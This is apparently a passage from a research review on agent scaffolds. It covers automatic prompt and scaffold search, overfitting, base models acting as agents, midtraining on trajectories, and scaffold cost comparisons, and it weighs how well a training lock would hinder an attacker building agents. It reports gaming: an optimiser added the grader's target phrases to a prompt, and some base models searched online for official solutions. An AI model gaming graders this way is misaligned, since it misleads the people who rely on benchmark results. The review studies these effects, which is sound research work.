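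GEPA is cheap to run, and its prompts can also help a model they weren't written for. Running it on GPT-4.1 Mini for all six benchmarks cost $86. Prompts that GEPA wrote for Qwen3-8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score from 53.0 to 62.0, close to the 65.2 it reached with prompts written for it.

### Rewriting the scaffold

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, introduced, searches over the scaffold's code. Its name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. The newer system tests each change instead. It started with a simple coding agent that could run commands and edit files, and then repeated this cycle 80 times:

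1. Pick an agent from the archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
2. Use the logs of its benchmark runs to propose one new feature.
3. Have the agent add this feature to its own code.
4. Test the new agent on 10 tasks, and on more if it does well.
5. Add the new agent to the archive if it can still edit code, even if its score has fallen.

On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source Python projects, the best agent's score rose from 20% to 50%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with frozen weights, ran the agents and wrote the changes. The archive helped because the best agent descended from two versions that scored worse than their parents. The search did worse when it always built on the latest agent, or when the original agent wrote all the changes.

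Some of the new features were better tools. For example, the first agent could edit a file only by replacing all of it, but a later one could replace a single passage. Other features had the agent attempt a task several times and use a separate model call to choose the best result. Part of the gain therefore came from making several attempts that the benchmark counted as one.

The improvements carried over to another model and another benchmark. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of Claude 3.5, the original scaffold scored 19.0% and the best one scored 59.5%. On Polyglot, a benchmark that covers several programming languages, the original scaffold scored 14.2% and the one developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9%.

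Zhang and colleagues deliberately started with a simple scaffold, and the best one the search found did about as well as the best open-source scaffold that people had built for SWE-bench. The search used a model that already had post-training for tool use, and it took about two weeks and a lot of paid model calls.

Several successors change how the search works. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine evaluates an agent by its descendants as well as its own score. Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its tools while working on a task. Hyperagents can also rewrite the procedure that produces the changes, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), and *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) puts the Mendel Gödel Machine in the same group.

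*Meta-Harness* (2026) uses Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to improve the scaffold, and lets it read the code, scores and logs of every earlier version. On TerminalBench-2, a set of command-line tasks, its best scaffold for Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked first among agents using that model. In *Self-Harness* (2026), the frozen model proposes changes to its own scaffold, and pass rates rose in all nine combinations of model and benchmark.

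### Gains that disappear on new tasks

A search that keeps whatever scores best will also keep some lucky results. Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling*, put a bound on this effect. If measured scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of about $s$, and the search keeps the best of $K$ candidates, the winner's score overstates its true quality by at most

$$s\sqrt{2 \ln K}$$

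on average. In their experiments, $s$ was 0.023 for a single pass through the tasks, so the best of 30 candidates could look up to 0.06 better than it was. Averaging four passes halves this. The bound covers only measurement noise, and a scaffold can also fit the particular tasks used in the search.

*Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) reports that GEPA expanded an agent's prompt from five lines to 195. Many of the lines were about individual tasks in the benchmark, and the additions included exact file paths and phrases that the grading program looked for in the output. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best Polyglot agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search, but 30.7% on the full benchmark.

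*Verify Smarter, Evolve Further* (2026) tested the methods from *Self-Harness* and *Meta-Harness* on tasks not used in the search. In 12 of 24 combinations of method, scaffold and benchmark, the new scaffold did worse than the original, by about ten points in the worst case. This paper, too, proposes a competing method. But *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026), which set out to measure where such gains come from, also concludes that in many settings much of the gain comes from overfitting or extra computation per task.

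Like written rules and memory, search is more likely to help with recurring mistakes. *Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?* (2026) gives examples such as stopping too early or doing steps in the wrong order. On WebShop, the simulated shop, the same search found no change worth keeping.

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, asked whether a better scaffold lets a model solve new tasks or only makes it succeed more often on tasks it could already solve. They used a benchmark that requires matching legal cases to criminal charges. On a single attempt, a 20-billion-parameter model with a scaffold improved by search scored 16 percentage points higher than a 120-billion-parameter model with the original scaffold. With 64 attempts each, the larger model solved 60% of the cases and the smaller one 56%. The smaller model had solved 53% in 64 attempts before the search,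 so the search mostly made it more consistent.

Tools can change this. One question in the same study asked about the producer of the film *Blow Out*. The original scaffold searched Wikipedia for the question, then for much the same thing, and never found the producer's page in 128 attempts. The new scaffold searched for the name that the first search had returned. It found the page in 125 attempts and answered correctly in 122, so the 8-billion-parameter model could evidently read the page once it was retrieved. But on the hardest Wikipedia questions as a group, no scaffold found by the automatic search matched a 32-billion-parameter model, with any number of attempts.

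### Search compared with training

Two studies from autumn 2026 compared scaffold search with weight training on the same small models. *WHALE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used questions that require searching Wikipedia, competition maths with a code tool, and chess puzzles. Tian and colleagues used a travel-planning benchmark scored from 0 to 1, and tested on 72 tasks that neither the search nor the training had used.

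| Task and model | Scaffold search | Weight training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia questions, Qwen3.5-2B | 38.3% | 38.3% | 48.3% |
| Maths, Qwen3.5-2B | 0.4% | 15.4% | 24.8% |
| Chess puzzles, Qwen3.5-4B | 19.8% | 22.2% | 29.8% |
| Travel planning, Qwen3.5-4B | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Travel planning, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

On the Wikipedia questions, search took 30,720 attempts to reach its best score, while training took 530,432. GRPO had only 24,000 attempts in the GEPA comparison, which may be part of the reason it did badly there, although the models and training methods differ. Kim, Lee and colleagues also report each run's best score on the test questions, which makes every method look somewhat better than it is. In the travel study, the training data came from runs with the improved scaffold, so the results in the training column partly depend on search.

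The counts also leave out the expert help that search got from the models that wrote the scaffolds. Claude Opus 4.7, a far stronger model, wrote the scaffolds for the 2-billion-parameter model, and Kimi K3 wrote the ones for travel planning. *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (2026) finds that such searches depend mainly on how well the designing model diagnoses failures. Some of what Claude and Kimi learned in training ends up in the scaffold as code and instructions, which a locked model can use just as it can use memories copied from a stronger model's agent. Kimi K3's weights are open, so the builder doesn't need a company's permission to use it.

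The original scaffold for the Wikipedia questions was easy for the designer to improve because it returned only one passage of at most 200 tokens and stopped after two turns. Automatic search raised the share of attempts that found a document containing the answer from 27% to 61%. Results on travel planning were more mixed. For the 4-billion-parameter model, automatic search cut the share of attempts that failed by looping or reaching the step limit from 64% to 37%, but the share that ended in a poor plan rose from 10% to 28%, as more attempts got far enough to produce one. Training the 9-billion-parameter model cut the share of poor plans from about 25% of attempts to about 5%.

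The limits of search were clearest in maths. The 2-billion-parameter model nearly always hit the length limit before giving an answer. Claude's scaffolds added length caps, turn limits and an extra step to recover a final answer, but almost none of these worked. Training taught the model to finish sooner, which cut the share of replies that hit the limit from 96% to 31%.

Even a little training made search more useful. After the first short round of weight updates, a search using 4,608 attempts raised the share of maths replies with a readable final answer by 3.5 percentage points, compared with 0.6 points from ten times as many attempts with the weights frozen throughout. A training lock would prevent that first round of updates.

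## Agents built on models with no post-training

Most of the models in these experiments already had post-training. A base model has only learned to continue text. If a scaffold can turn one into a good agent, then agents don't need post-training, and a training lock on a base model would prevent very little.

Early results suggested that scaffolds couldn't turn models with no post-training into capable agents. In 2024, researchers with access to the base version of GPT-4 compared it with versions that OpenAI had post-trained, using 195 tasks such as repairing a faulty server, building a small web service and answering research questions. The base version, whose prompt included an example of an agent at work, solved 5% of the tasks (±2 points) in a simple scaffold that could run commands and Python code. The post-trained version from June 2023 solved 30% (±6 points) in the same scaffold.

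The researchers then improved the scaffold by adding tools, rewriting the prompts, and having a second model choose the best of eight proposed actions at each step. The score rose to 38%, a gain small enough to be due to chance. The second model was a copy of the first that they had fine-tuned on about 9,000 human ratings, so the gain wasn't purely from scaffolding either.

On these figures, post-training added about 25 points and a better scaffold added 8. But the researchers spent only a day or two on the prompt for the base version, and they thought more work would probably narrow the gap. They also included some groups of tasks only after seeing a post-trained model solve a few of the tasks in them, which may have exaggerated the differences.

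### Questions in place of tasks

For some time afterwards, researchers mostly tested base models on parts of an agent's job. Qin, Xi and colleagues (2025) wrote in *APTBench* that running base models on whole agent tasks was "not feasible" because the models struggle with complex instructions and many turns. APTBench instead breaks the work into questions. In some, the model sees the first part of a successful attempt and either picks the next step of the plan from several choices or writes the next command. In others, it has to find a bug or choose the fix that works.

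APTBench's software section has 3,727 questions, on which the best base model, Kimi K2, averaged 52.6%. Among Qwen3 models, the average rose from 24.3% at 1.7 billion parameters to 38.8% at 4 billion and 41.6% at both 8 and 30 billion. Size mattered little beyond about 4 billion parameters. GLM-4.5-Air averaged 41.9% and Llama 4 Scout 34.9%, although both have a little over 100 billion parameters. Qin, Xi and colleagues think the main reason for this gap is that some developers chose pretraining data with agents in mind.

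No base model wrote the correct next command for a bug fix more than about 30% of the time. This understates their ability, since the answer had to match the recorded command exactly, even if another would have worked as well. Some of the multiple-choice questions also have a wrong official answer or more than one right answer, according to a check of 1,682 of them in *Before They Can Solve* (Yu, Bukharin and colleagues, 2026).

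A larger problem is that none of the questions requires the model to continue from its own mistakes, as an agent has to.

### Giving the model a log to continue

A year later, some of the same researchers found a way to run the whole tasks. Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, introduced ASAP, short for Agent Scaffold Adaptation for Pretraining Evaluation. ASAP doesn't ask a base model to follow instructions in a conversation. It presents the job as a half-finished log, which the model continues like any other document:

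1. The scaffold begins a text log with the task and the first three steps of another model's attempt at that task.
2. It adds a heading that marks the start of a thought. The base model continues with some reasoning and then a command between two XML tags, which are labels that show where something begins and ends.
3. The scaffold stops the model at the closing tag, runs the command, and adds the result to the log between another pair of tags.
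4. It repeats this until the model writes a tag that submits its work, reaches 30 steps, or gets stuck repeating itself.

For the faulty function in the online shop, the borrowed steps might be listing the project's files, searching for the function's name and opening the file that contains it. The base model would then have to find the mistake, edit the line and run the tests.

The borrowed steps came from Kimi K2.5, GLM-5.2 or MiniMax M2.7, all of which had post-training. For a given task, every base model received the same steps. Qin, Huang and colleagues checked that the steps didn't reveal the solution, and used only three because longer extracts sometimes contained part of the correct fix.

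The scaffold also helps with two common failures. If the model submits its work before editing any source file, the scaffold rejects the submission once, with a hint to edit at least one. If the model repeats an action without making progress, the scaffold skips the action and suggests a different approach. Each hint appears only once, and the scaffold does not intervene if the model makes the same mistake again.

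### What six base models could do

Qin, Huang and colleagues ran six open-weight base models eight times on each task in three benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench 2.1 and BrowseComp-Plus. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems, which they ran in two open-source scaffolds, SWE-agent and OpenHands. Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 command-line tasks, and BrowseComp-Plus has 830 questions that take a lot of searching to answer.

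Each cell below gives three percentages: pass@1, pass@8 and the share of tasks solved in all eight runs.

| Base model | SWE-bench Verified, SWE-agent | SWE-bench Verified, OpenHands | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | BrowseComp-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.4 / 24.2 / 0 | 4.0 / 14.4 / 0 | 13.8 / 20.2 / 5.6 | 17.4 / 32.9 / 3.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.9 / 46.6 / 3.2 | 33.0 / 55.4 / 10.2 | 19.8 / 30.3 / 11.2 | 20.5 / 34.9 / 6.5 |
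| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 34.2 / 56.2 / 13.4 | 39.2 / 61.8 / 13.8 | 26.7 / 44.9 / 12.4 | 26.3 / 43.0 / 11.7 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 7.1 / 23.0 / 0 | 4.7 / 18.2 / 0 | 12.5 / 20.2 / 4.5 | 14.6 / 30.7 / 2.4 |
| GLM-4.5 | 16.0 / 41.4 / 0.8 | 19.7 / 44.8 / 2.2 | 16.0 / 33.7 / 6.7 | 23.3 / 37.5 / 9.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 37.7 / 59.4 / 16.4 | 37.5 / 60.8 / 14.0 | 25.8 / 41.6 / 11.2 | 29.4 / 46.5 / 15.1 |

These results are far better than base GPT-4's 5% would suggest, although the tasks are different. The best pass@1 on SWE-bench Verified was 39.23%, by Qwen3.5-35B-A3B in OpenHands. Its pass@8 was 61.80%, so a model with no post-training could fix more than half of these bugs if it had eight attempts at each and a perfect way of picking a correct one.

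It was much less reliable than that. Of the 500 problems, it solved 69 in all eight runs, 240 in only some runs, and 191 in none. In SWE-agent, the two weakest models each solved more than a fifth of the problems at least once, but neither solved any problem in every run.

Few of the successes can have come from looking up the answer online. In SWE-agent, the models tried to use the internet in 144 of 24,000 attempts, and they seemed to be searching for the official solution in only 17 of those.

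Model size was again a poor guide to performance. Qwen3.5-9B outscored the 355-billion-parameter GLM-4.5 on SWE-bench Verified, though GLM-4.5 scored higher on BrowseComp-Plus. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B is only slightly larger than Qwen3-30B-A3B, from the previous Qwen generation, but its pass@1 in OpenHands was almost ten times as high, so the two generations must differ in more than size.

### Format and borrowed steps

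The layout of the log made a large difference. Qin, Huang and colleagues ran 100 problems from SWE-bench Verified three times each in four formats: JSON, a strict format many programs use to exchange data; Markdown, the light formatting common in project documentation; XML tags alone; and Markdown for the reasoning with XML tags for commands and results.

Each model's weights and the tasks stayed the same across formats. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B had a pass@1 of 4.33% with everything in JSON, 21.67% with Markdown, 27.00% with XML and 33.00% with the combination. MiMo-V2.5 went from 14.67% with JSON to 42.00% with the combination.

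JSON is awkward for code because the model has to escape every quotation mark and line break, and one mistake can make the whole reply unreadable. A base model that understands a bug can therefore fail because of an escaping error. The choice of format alone can change a score almost eightfold, so a low score for a base model may reflect the scaffold more than the model. The same caution applies to the GPT-4 result, because little time went into the prompt.

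The borrowed steps also helped, but both models solved some problems without them. On the same 100 problems, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B had a pass@1 of 24.00% with no borrowed steps, 27.67% with one and 33.00% with three. For MiMo-V2.5, the figures were 28.00%, 32.00% and 42.00%. Replacing the borrowed steps with new ones written by another model changed the scores by at most three points.

It's hard to say how much of this help a builder could get in practice. The borrowed steps came from an attempt at the same task, so they could point the base model to the right files as well as show it the format. Someone who can run Kimi K2.5 for the first three steps can usually run it for the rest, and would have little reason to switch to a weaker model. A person could instead type the first few commands, which would take a minute or two per task. The scores with no borrowed steps are the safer guide to what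 a base model can do on its own.

Yu and colleagues, mostly at NVIDIA, got much worse results when they gave six base models only the statement of each SWE-bench Verified problem. Five of the six solved none, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, whose post-trained version solves 80.6%. The exception was Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which solved 20.2%, close to its 24% in ASAP without borrowed steps. Yu and colleagues suggest that this model was more familiar with text in the format of an agent's record.

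The five models that scored zero could often recognise an edit that fixes a bug, even though they couldn't work through the steps that lead to one. In another test, Yu and colleagues replayed successful attempts by strong agents, running the project's tests after each code change to find the edit that first made them pass. They then showed the base models the record of the attempt up to that edit and asked them to pick it out from three others that had failed. On problems from SWE-bench Verified, the five models chose correctly between 34% and 59% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

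Neither team tried those five models with ASAP's log format and hints, so it isn't clear how many of the zeros a better scaffold could have prevented. The experiment would be easy to run, and its result matters to any developer who plans to rely on a base model being unable to act as an agent.

### The same model before and after post-training

Qin, Huang and colleagues also compared two of the base models with their post-trained versions on SWE-bench Verified. The figures are percentages.

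| Behaviour | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, base | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, post-trained | MiMo-V2.5, base | MiMo-V2.5, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved the problem | 34.2 | 49.4 | 37.7 | 74.0 |
| Made a valid edit to the source code | 70.0 | 79.4 | 62.1 | 96.3 |
| Ran tests | 85.9 | 96.8 | 76.8 | 99.8 |
| Made a valid new edit after a failed test | 31.8 | 63.8 | 28.3 | 57.3 |
| Submitted its work | 20.6 | 52.2 | 26.8 | 89.0 |
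| Left no change to the code | 22.6 | 13.0 | 34.7 | 1.6 |

The base models already edited code and ran tests in most attempts, but after a failed test they made a valid new edit only about 30% of the time, compared with about 60% for the post-trained versions. In the online-shop example, a base model would often delete the `+ 1`, get a failure on the 21-item test, and then not fix the line.

The base version of Qwen solved the problem in 34.2% of attempts but submitted its work in only 20.6%. In at least 13.6% of attempts, then, it fixed the bug without ever saying it had finished, and the grader gave it credit for the edits it left behind. A builder could deal with this by having the scaffold stop the run when the project's tests pass. Getting the model to understand why a test failed is much harder, because the scaffold already puts the test's output into the log and the base model often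 fails to use it.

The two base models also failed in different ways. In the 300 attempts at the sample of 100 problems, Qwen changed the code more often, but only 43.6% of its changes were correct. It tended to edit the wrong part of the program, fix only part of the problem or change more than it needed to. MiMo's changes were correct 63.3% of the time, but about a third of its attempts ended with the code unchanged because it kept exploring or gave up. A prompt that pushes the model to make an edit might help MiMo, but it would probably do little for Qwen.

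The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of post-training, because the base models ran in ASAP with borrowed steps and hints, while the post-trained models ran in the original SWE-agent without either. This favoured the base models, so the real gaps may well be larger than 15 and 36 points.

Another reason the gap for Qwen looks too small is that Yu and colleagues list a score of 69.2% for the same post-trained model on the same benchmark, 20 points higher than it scored here. Results vary between scaffolds, but the higher score suggests that this setup didn't suit the post-trained model.

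Even with eight attempts per problem, the base version of MiMo did not match the post-trained version's single attempt. The base version, run in SWE-agent, solved 59.4% of the problems at least once, while the post-trained version solved 74.0%.

A small amount of training helped the weak base models most. Qin, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned four of them on the same 70,000 examples and tested them again in SWE-agent:

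| Model | Pass@1 as a base model in ASAP | Pass@1 after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 7.1% | 18.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.4% | 19.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.9% | 24.6% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 34.2% | 37.5% |

A lock that blocked this round of training would have lowered the score of an attacker's agent by about 12 points with either of the two weaker models and about 3 with either of the stronger ones. These are low estimates of the loss, because the researchers gave all four models the same quick training and didn't try to get the best agent out of each. The training didn't change the ranking of the four models, which fits a result from Yu and colleagues. They had ten base models take over from a strong agent just before its decisive edit. Ranking the base models by how often they finished the task gave almost the same order as ranking their post-trained versions by score.

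### Base models that have already seen agents at work

A "base" model used to be one that had learned from web pages, books and code and had seen very little of how an agent works. Many developers now add a stage called midtraining between ordinary pretraining and post-training. The model still learns by predicting the next token, but on data chosen for particular skills. For coding models, this data includes many agent trajectories. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) reports such a stage in Qwen3-Coder-Next, GLM-5, Kimi-Dev and Composer 2, and adds that developers rarely explain how they build the data.

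The good results in ASAP show that some base models can act without post-training, but they don't show that reading ordinary text is enough to learn how. At least one of the six models belongs to a family whose training included agent data. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) mention that GLM-4.5's midtraining included synthetic agent trajectories.

The best evidence on this comes from a model that Qin, Huang and colleagues trained, because they knew what went into it at each stage. It has 30 billion parameters, with about 3 billion of them active for each token. The first stage was general pretraining. The second used better data, including questions with answers and examples of following instructions, but no agent trajectories. The third added text resembling trajectories and lengthened the training context from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. Two more stages continued with trajectories and extended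 the context to 128,000 and then 256,000 tokens.

The model solved 10.15% of SWE-bench Verified in ASAP on one attempt after the second stage and 27.30% after the third. Most of that gain had appeared two thirds of the way through the third stage. The last two stages raised the score only to 30.65%.

In the records of the model's attempts, the share of steps that the scaffold could read rose from 88.8% to 99.4% between the first and second stages, and the share of valid tool requests rose from 79.8% to 97.1%. So the model learned to follow the format without seeing any trajectories. But only 36.3% of its attempts produced a change that the scaffold could apply to the code. After the third stage, that share rose to 63.9%, and the model ran tests more often and got stuck in loops less often.

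The experiment introduced trajectories and longer context together, so it can't separate their effects. An agent's log soon grows past 8,000 tokens, and the second-stage model had to use a technique for extending its context beyond its training length. Some of the jump from 10% to 27% may therefore come from the longer context rather than from training on trajectories.

Singhal and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison at NVIDIA. They took a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model and gave it 100 billion tokens of midtraining in two versions. One contained only natural material from software projects, such as whole repositories and records of code changes. In the other, 10% of the tokens came from agent trajectories. Both versions, and the original model, then had the same fine-tuning on agent data:

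| Benchmark | No midtraining | Midtraining without trajectories | Midtraining with trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 59.7% | 60.5% | 63.5% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 55.9% | 57.1% | 59.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 22.9% | 18.5% | 25.1% |

On the two SWE-bench tests, the natural material alone produced between a fifth and a third of the gain, and adding the trajectories produced the rest. On Terminal-Bench, only the version with trajectories improved. The gain was larger when Singhal and colleagues tried the models in other scaffolds. The average SWE-bench Verified score across six of them was 48.1% with no midtraining, 49.9% with midtraining on the natural material alone and 59.8% when midtraining included trajectories. The trajectories came from more than ten scaffolds, which may have made the model less dependent on any one format. Each comparison was a single run,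 so differences of a point or two mean little.

This experiment measured the models after fine-tuning, so it shows that trajectories help a model become a better agent once it is fine-tuned, but not how well it would act if frozen right after midtraining. The other large experiments on agent data in pretraining have the same limitation.

Su and colleagues at Alibaba made AgentFounder, a model for web research, by further pretraining a Qwen3 base model on about 300 billion tokens. Real searches at that scale would have been too expensive, so they had language models write most of the data without running any tools. Some of the data consists of questions with a plan and a first tool request. The rest reuses old trajectories. For each step, a language model writes several alternatives to what the agent did, and the training text lists all the options, the one the agent took and the real result.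 The text ends with whether the attempt succeeded, which makes even failed attempts useful for training.

Su and colleagues then fine-tuned AgentFounder and the original base model on each of three datasets. On BrowseComp, a set of questions that require persistent searching, the original model scored 24.5% to 28.6% and AgentFounder scored 31.4% to 39.9%. The gains on GAIA were smaller, ranging from 1.0 to 5.8 points.

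The original model did reasonably well after fine-tuning even without the additional pretraining, while the general post-trained Qwen3 model of the same size scored 0.5% on BrowseComp with tools. Fine-tuning on trajectories therefore seems to have mattered more for this kind of work than the additional pretraining, and a lock would have prevented that fine-tuning.

Yandex's Alice AI Team (2026) found in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* that teaching its model to reason well wasn't enough to make it a good agent. The team first trained the model on long solutions to hard problems, with no examples of tool use. After the same initial fine-tuning for agent tasks, it did much worse than Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on most agent benchmarks. Adding tool-use trajectories during pretraining closed much of the gap, and the model matched or beat Qwen on some tasks.

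The added data included about 7 billion tokens of work in invented databases, where an agent has to find, create, change and delete records. Another billion tokens came from search questions that a program built by following links between documents, up to ten in a chain. The team also added software trajectories, using the approach of *daVinci-Dev* (2026), which argues that training data should preserve the cycle of action and result that an agent encounters in use.

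The Alice AI Team also compared the model before and after the whole stage of reasoning and agent training, again giving both versions the same fine-tuning afterwards. The score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 31.0% to 54.2%. On VitaBench, a set of tasks modelled on everyday services, the chance of at least one success in four attempts rose from 36.5% to 52.0%. These gains come from reasoning and agent data together. In a separate comparison, agent data in pretraining made later reinforcement learning steadier and improved the final result.

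Such data is becoming plentiful. *SWE-Universe* (2026) describes midtraining on 500,000 successful trajectories from five scaffolds, about 30 billion tokens in total, and reports that results kept improving as training went on. Singhal and colleagues collected over a million trajectories for their experiments and have since more than doubled the number of tokens.

A lock added when a base model is released as a tool can't remove what the model learned from trajectories in pretraining. A developer who wanted the model to remain a poor agent would have to keep trajectories out of the pretraining data, much as O'Brien and colleagues filtered out documents about dangerous biology. Even then, the model might have some ability as an agent. The model that Qin, Huang and colleagues trained had seen no trajectories by the end of its second stage, and it still fixed one bug in ten with borrowed steps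 and a few hints.

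## Different scaffolds around the same model

Changing only the format of the log raised one base model's success rate at fixing bugs from about 4% to 33%. Most people who build agents, however, start with a model that already has agentic training. For those models, some researchers find that changing only the scaffold makes a difference of about one point, while others report 28 points, or more than 50. Most of the large gaps come from scaffolds that lacked something the task needed or couldn't use what the model wrote. Complete scaffolds usually get similar scores from the same model, sometimes at very different costs.

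### Similar scores from complete scaffolds

METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, usually runs models in one of two general-purpose scaffolds. One is a plain ReAct loop. The other, Triframe, has the model propose several actions at each step and rate them, then carries out the best. In February 2026 METR compared these scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex by time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long it takes a skilled person) that an agent completes half the time. Neither product was significantly better, though sceptics had expected both to do much better because Anthropic and OpenAI had put so much work into them. METR resampled its results many times to see how much chance could explain. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples with Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5% with GPT-5.

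The products may have been at a disadvantage, because people mostly use them interactively, whereas METR's agents worked alone. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes finished by offering to do more work, even though no user was present.

An agent that attempts the same tasks twice gets different results, so a comparison based on one run of each scaffold can mislead. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) therefore compares the effect of swapping scaffolds with the effect of rerunning the same one. It tested seven models on the 45 hardest problems in SWE-bench Verified, and four of those models on 447 others. The scaffolds were Claude Code, the open-source OpenCode, and mini-SWE-agent, which is about 100 lines of Python and gives the model only a command line. On the hard problems, swapping the scaffold changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same as rerunning the same scaffold, while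 swapping the model changed 26%. On the larger set, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points across the four models, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +1.2.

The results for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash show how easily a single run can be misleading. In the first run on the larger set, all three scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of each other. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant gap that would have looked like a real effect if published alone. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and not statistically significant.

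*Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) tested models on private repair tasks and recent contest problems, whose answers they were unlikely to have seen in training. Each model ran in its developer's own scaffold and in a neutral one. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 48.8% of the tasks in Anthropic's scaffold and 50.0% in the neutral one. GPT-5.5 solved 55.6% in OpenAI's and 54.4% in the neutral one. With only 80 tasks, the true differences could be several points in either direction (−10.0 to +7.5 for Opus).

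The average for Opus may also combine two larger, opposite effects. Anthropic's scaffold did 9 points worse on the 61 repair tasks and 24 points better on the 19 contest problems. Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the results, so the pattern needs testing on new tasks.

Other comparisons of coding agents found similar results. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) ran two models in three scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro. Depending on the scaffold, Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 48% to 50% of the tasks and MiniMax M2.5 solved 38% to 46%. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three open-weight models in three scaffolds on 642 tasks. For GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, the only significant difference between any two scaffolds was 1.7 points. The third model, Inkling, scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower in one scaffold than in the other two.

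Adding features to a scaffold can even make an agent perform worse. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave agents chains of requests to carry out on the same codebase, and compared mini-SWE-agent with three scaffolds that have more features. Of 12 comparisons across four models, five clearly favoured mini-SWE-agent and none clearly favoured the other scaffold.

Swapping scaffolds also did little for reliability. In Arjmandi's study, Opus solved 42.3% of tasks on both attempts in Anthropic's scaffold and 44.9% in the neutral one. With either Claude Code or a minimal scaffold called Pi, Opus 4.8 solved eight of the 21 long biology tasks in *scBench-Long* (2026) at least once and two in all three runs.

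### The bill

Cost varies more than accuracy between scaffolds. Each call to the model usually resends the whole history, so the cost of a task depends on the length of the fixed instructions and tool descriptions, how much of the history the scaffold keeps, and how many steps the model takes. Liu and Han measured the fixed text at 16,600 tokens in Claude Code, 7,000 in OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent. Over 100 calls, that comes to 1.66 million tokens for Claude Code and 80,000 for mini-SWE-agent, though model providers charge less for text they have recently processed.

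With GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code succeeded in 41 of 90 attempts and OpenCode in 36, a difference that could easily be chance, but Claude Code cost about three times as much per solved task. But short instructions don't guarantee low costs. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent took 141 steps per task, compared with 104 for Claude Code, and used the most tokens of the three scaffolds. With Claude Opus 5.5, the most expensive scaffold cost only 8% more than the cheapest.

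*A coding agent's harness can triple its cost* (Dickson, 2026) describes a similar result from Berkeley, where researchers tested seven models in three scaffolds. They found that the choice of scaffold changed pass rates by a few points but multiplied the cost.

Vats and Golev report that OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another scaffold, Goose, but that ratio is probably too high. For Qwen, they recorded 28,142 tokens per solved task with Goose, or roughly 13,500 per attempt. Those attempts averaged 18 turns, so each turn used about 750 tokens, which is too few to hold the instructions and a growing history. Goose's count therefore probably leaves out much of the text sent again on each turn. Vats and Golev also list differences in token accounting as a possible cause of the gap.

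Arjmandi had to withdraw the cost results in an earlier version of his paper because his software had counted some tokens twice for the neutral scaffold. On the corrected figures, that scaffold cost 1.3 to 1.6 times as much per solved task with Opus and 1.2 times as much with GPT-5.5. But usage records are missing for 58 of the Opus runs, enough that including them could reverse which scaffold cost more.

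For someone running a frozen model on their own hardware, generating tokens takes time. A scaffold that uses a third as many tokens allows three attempts in the time another scaffold takes for one. If a test can pick out the successful attempt, the extra attempts may be more useful than a few points of pass@1.

### What the weak scaffolds lacked

The largest difference in scores in this literature comes from how a scaffold was connected to a benchmark. In *Claw-SWE-Bench*, Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026) connected OpenClaw, a general assistant scaffold, to a benchmark of 350 software problems in two ways. With the same model, GLM 5.1, the agent solved 19.3% of the problems through a bare connection and 71.2% through a full one.

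With the bare connection, the model had to write its changes as a diff, a text that lists which lines to remove and add and where they go. In the full version, the model edited the files with tools, and a program worked out the diff afterwards. The benchmark couldn't apply 69.1% of the diffs from the bare connection. In the online-shop example, the model could write a correct replacement for the faulty line and still fail because it had miscounted the lines above it. When the diff could be applied, about 62% of attempts solved the problem, which is not far below the full version's rate, so most of the 52-point gap came from mistakes in writing the diffs.

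Zheng and colleagues then gave seven scaffolds equally good connections and ran each three times with three models. The best and worst scaffolds differed by 10 points with both GLM 5.1 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and by 24 with Qwen 3.6-flash. GenericAgent, a scaffold designed to save tokens, came last with every model. With GLM, it cost $86 for the whole benchmark, while most of the others cost between $338 and $525. Without GenericAgent and a version of it improved by automatic search, the gaps shrink to about 4 points for GLM, 6 for DeepSeek and 10 for Qwen.

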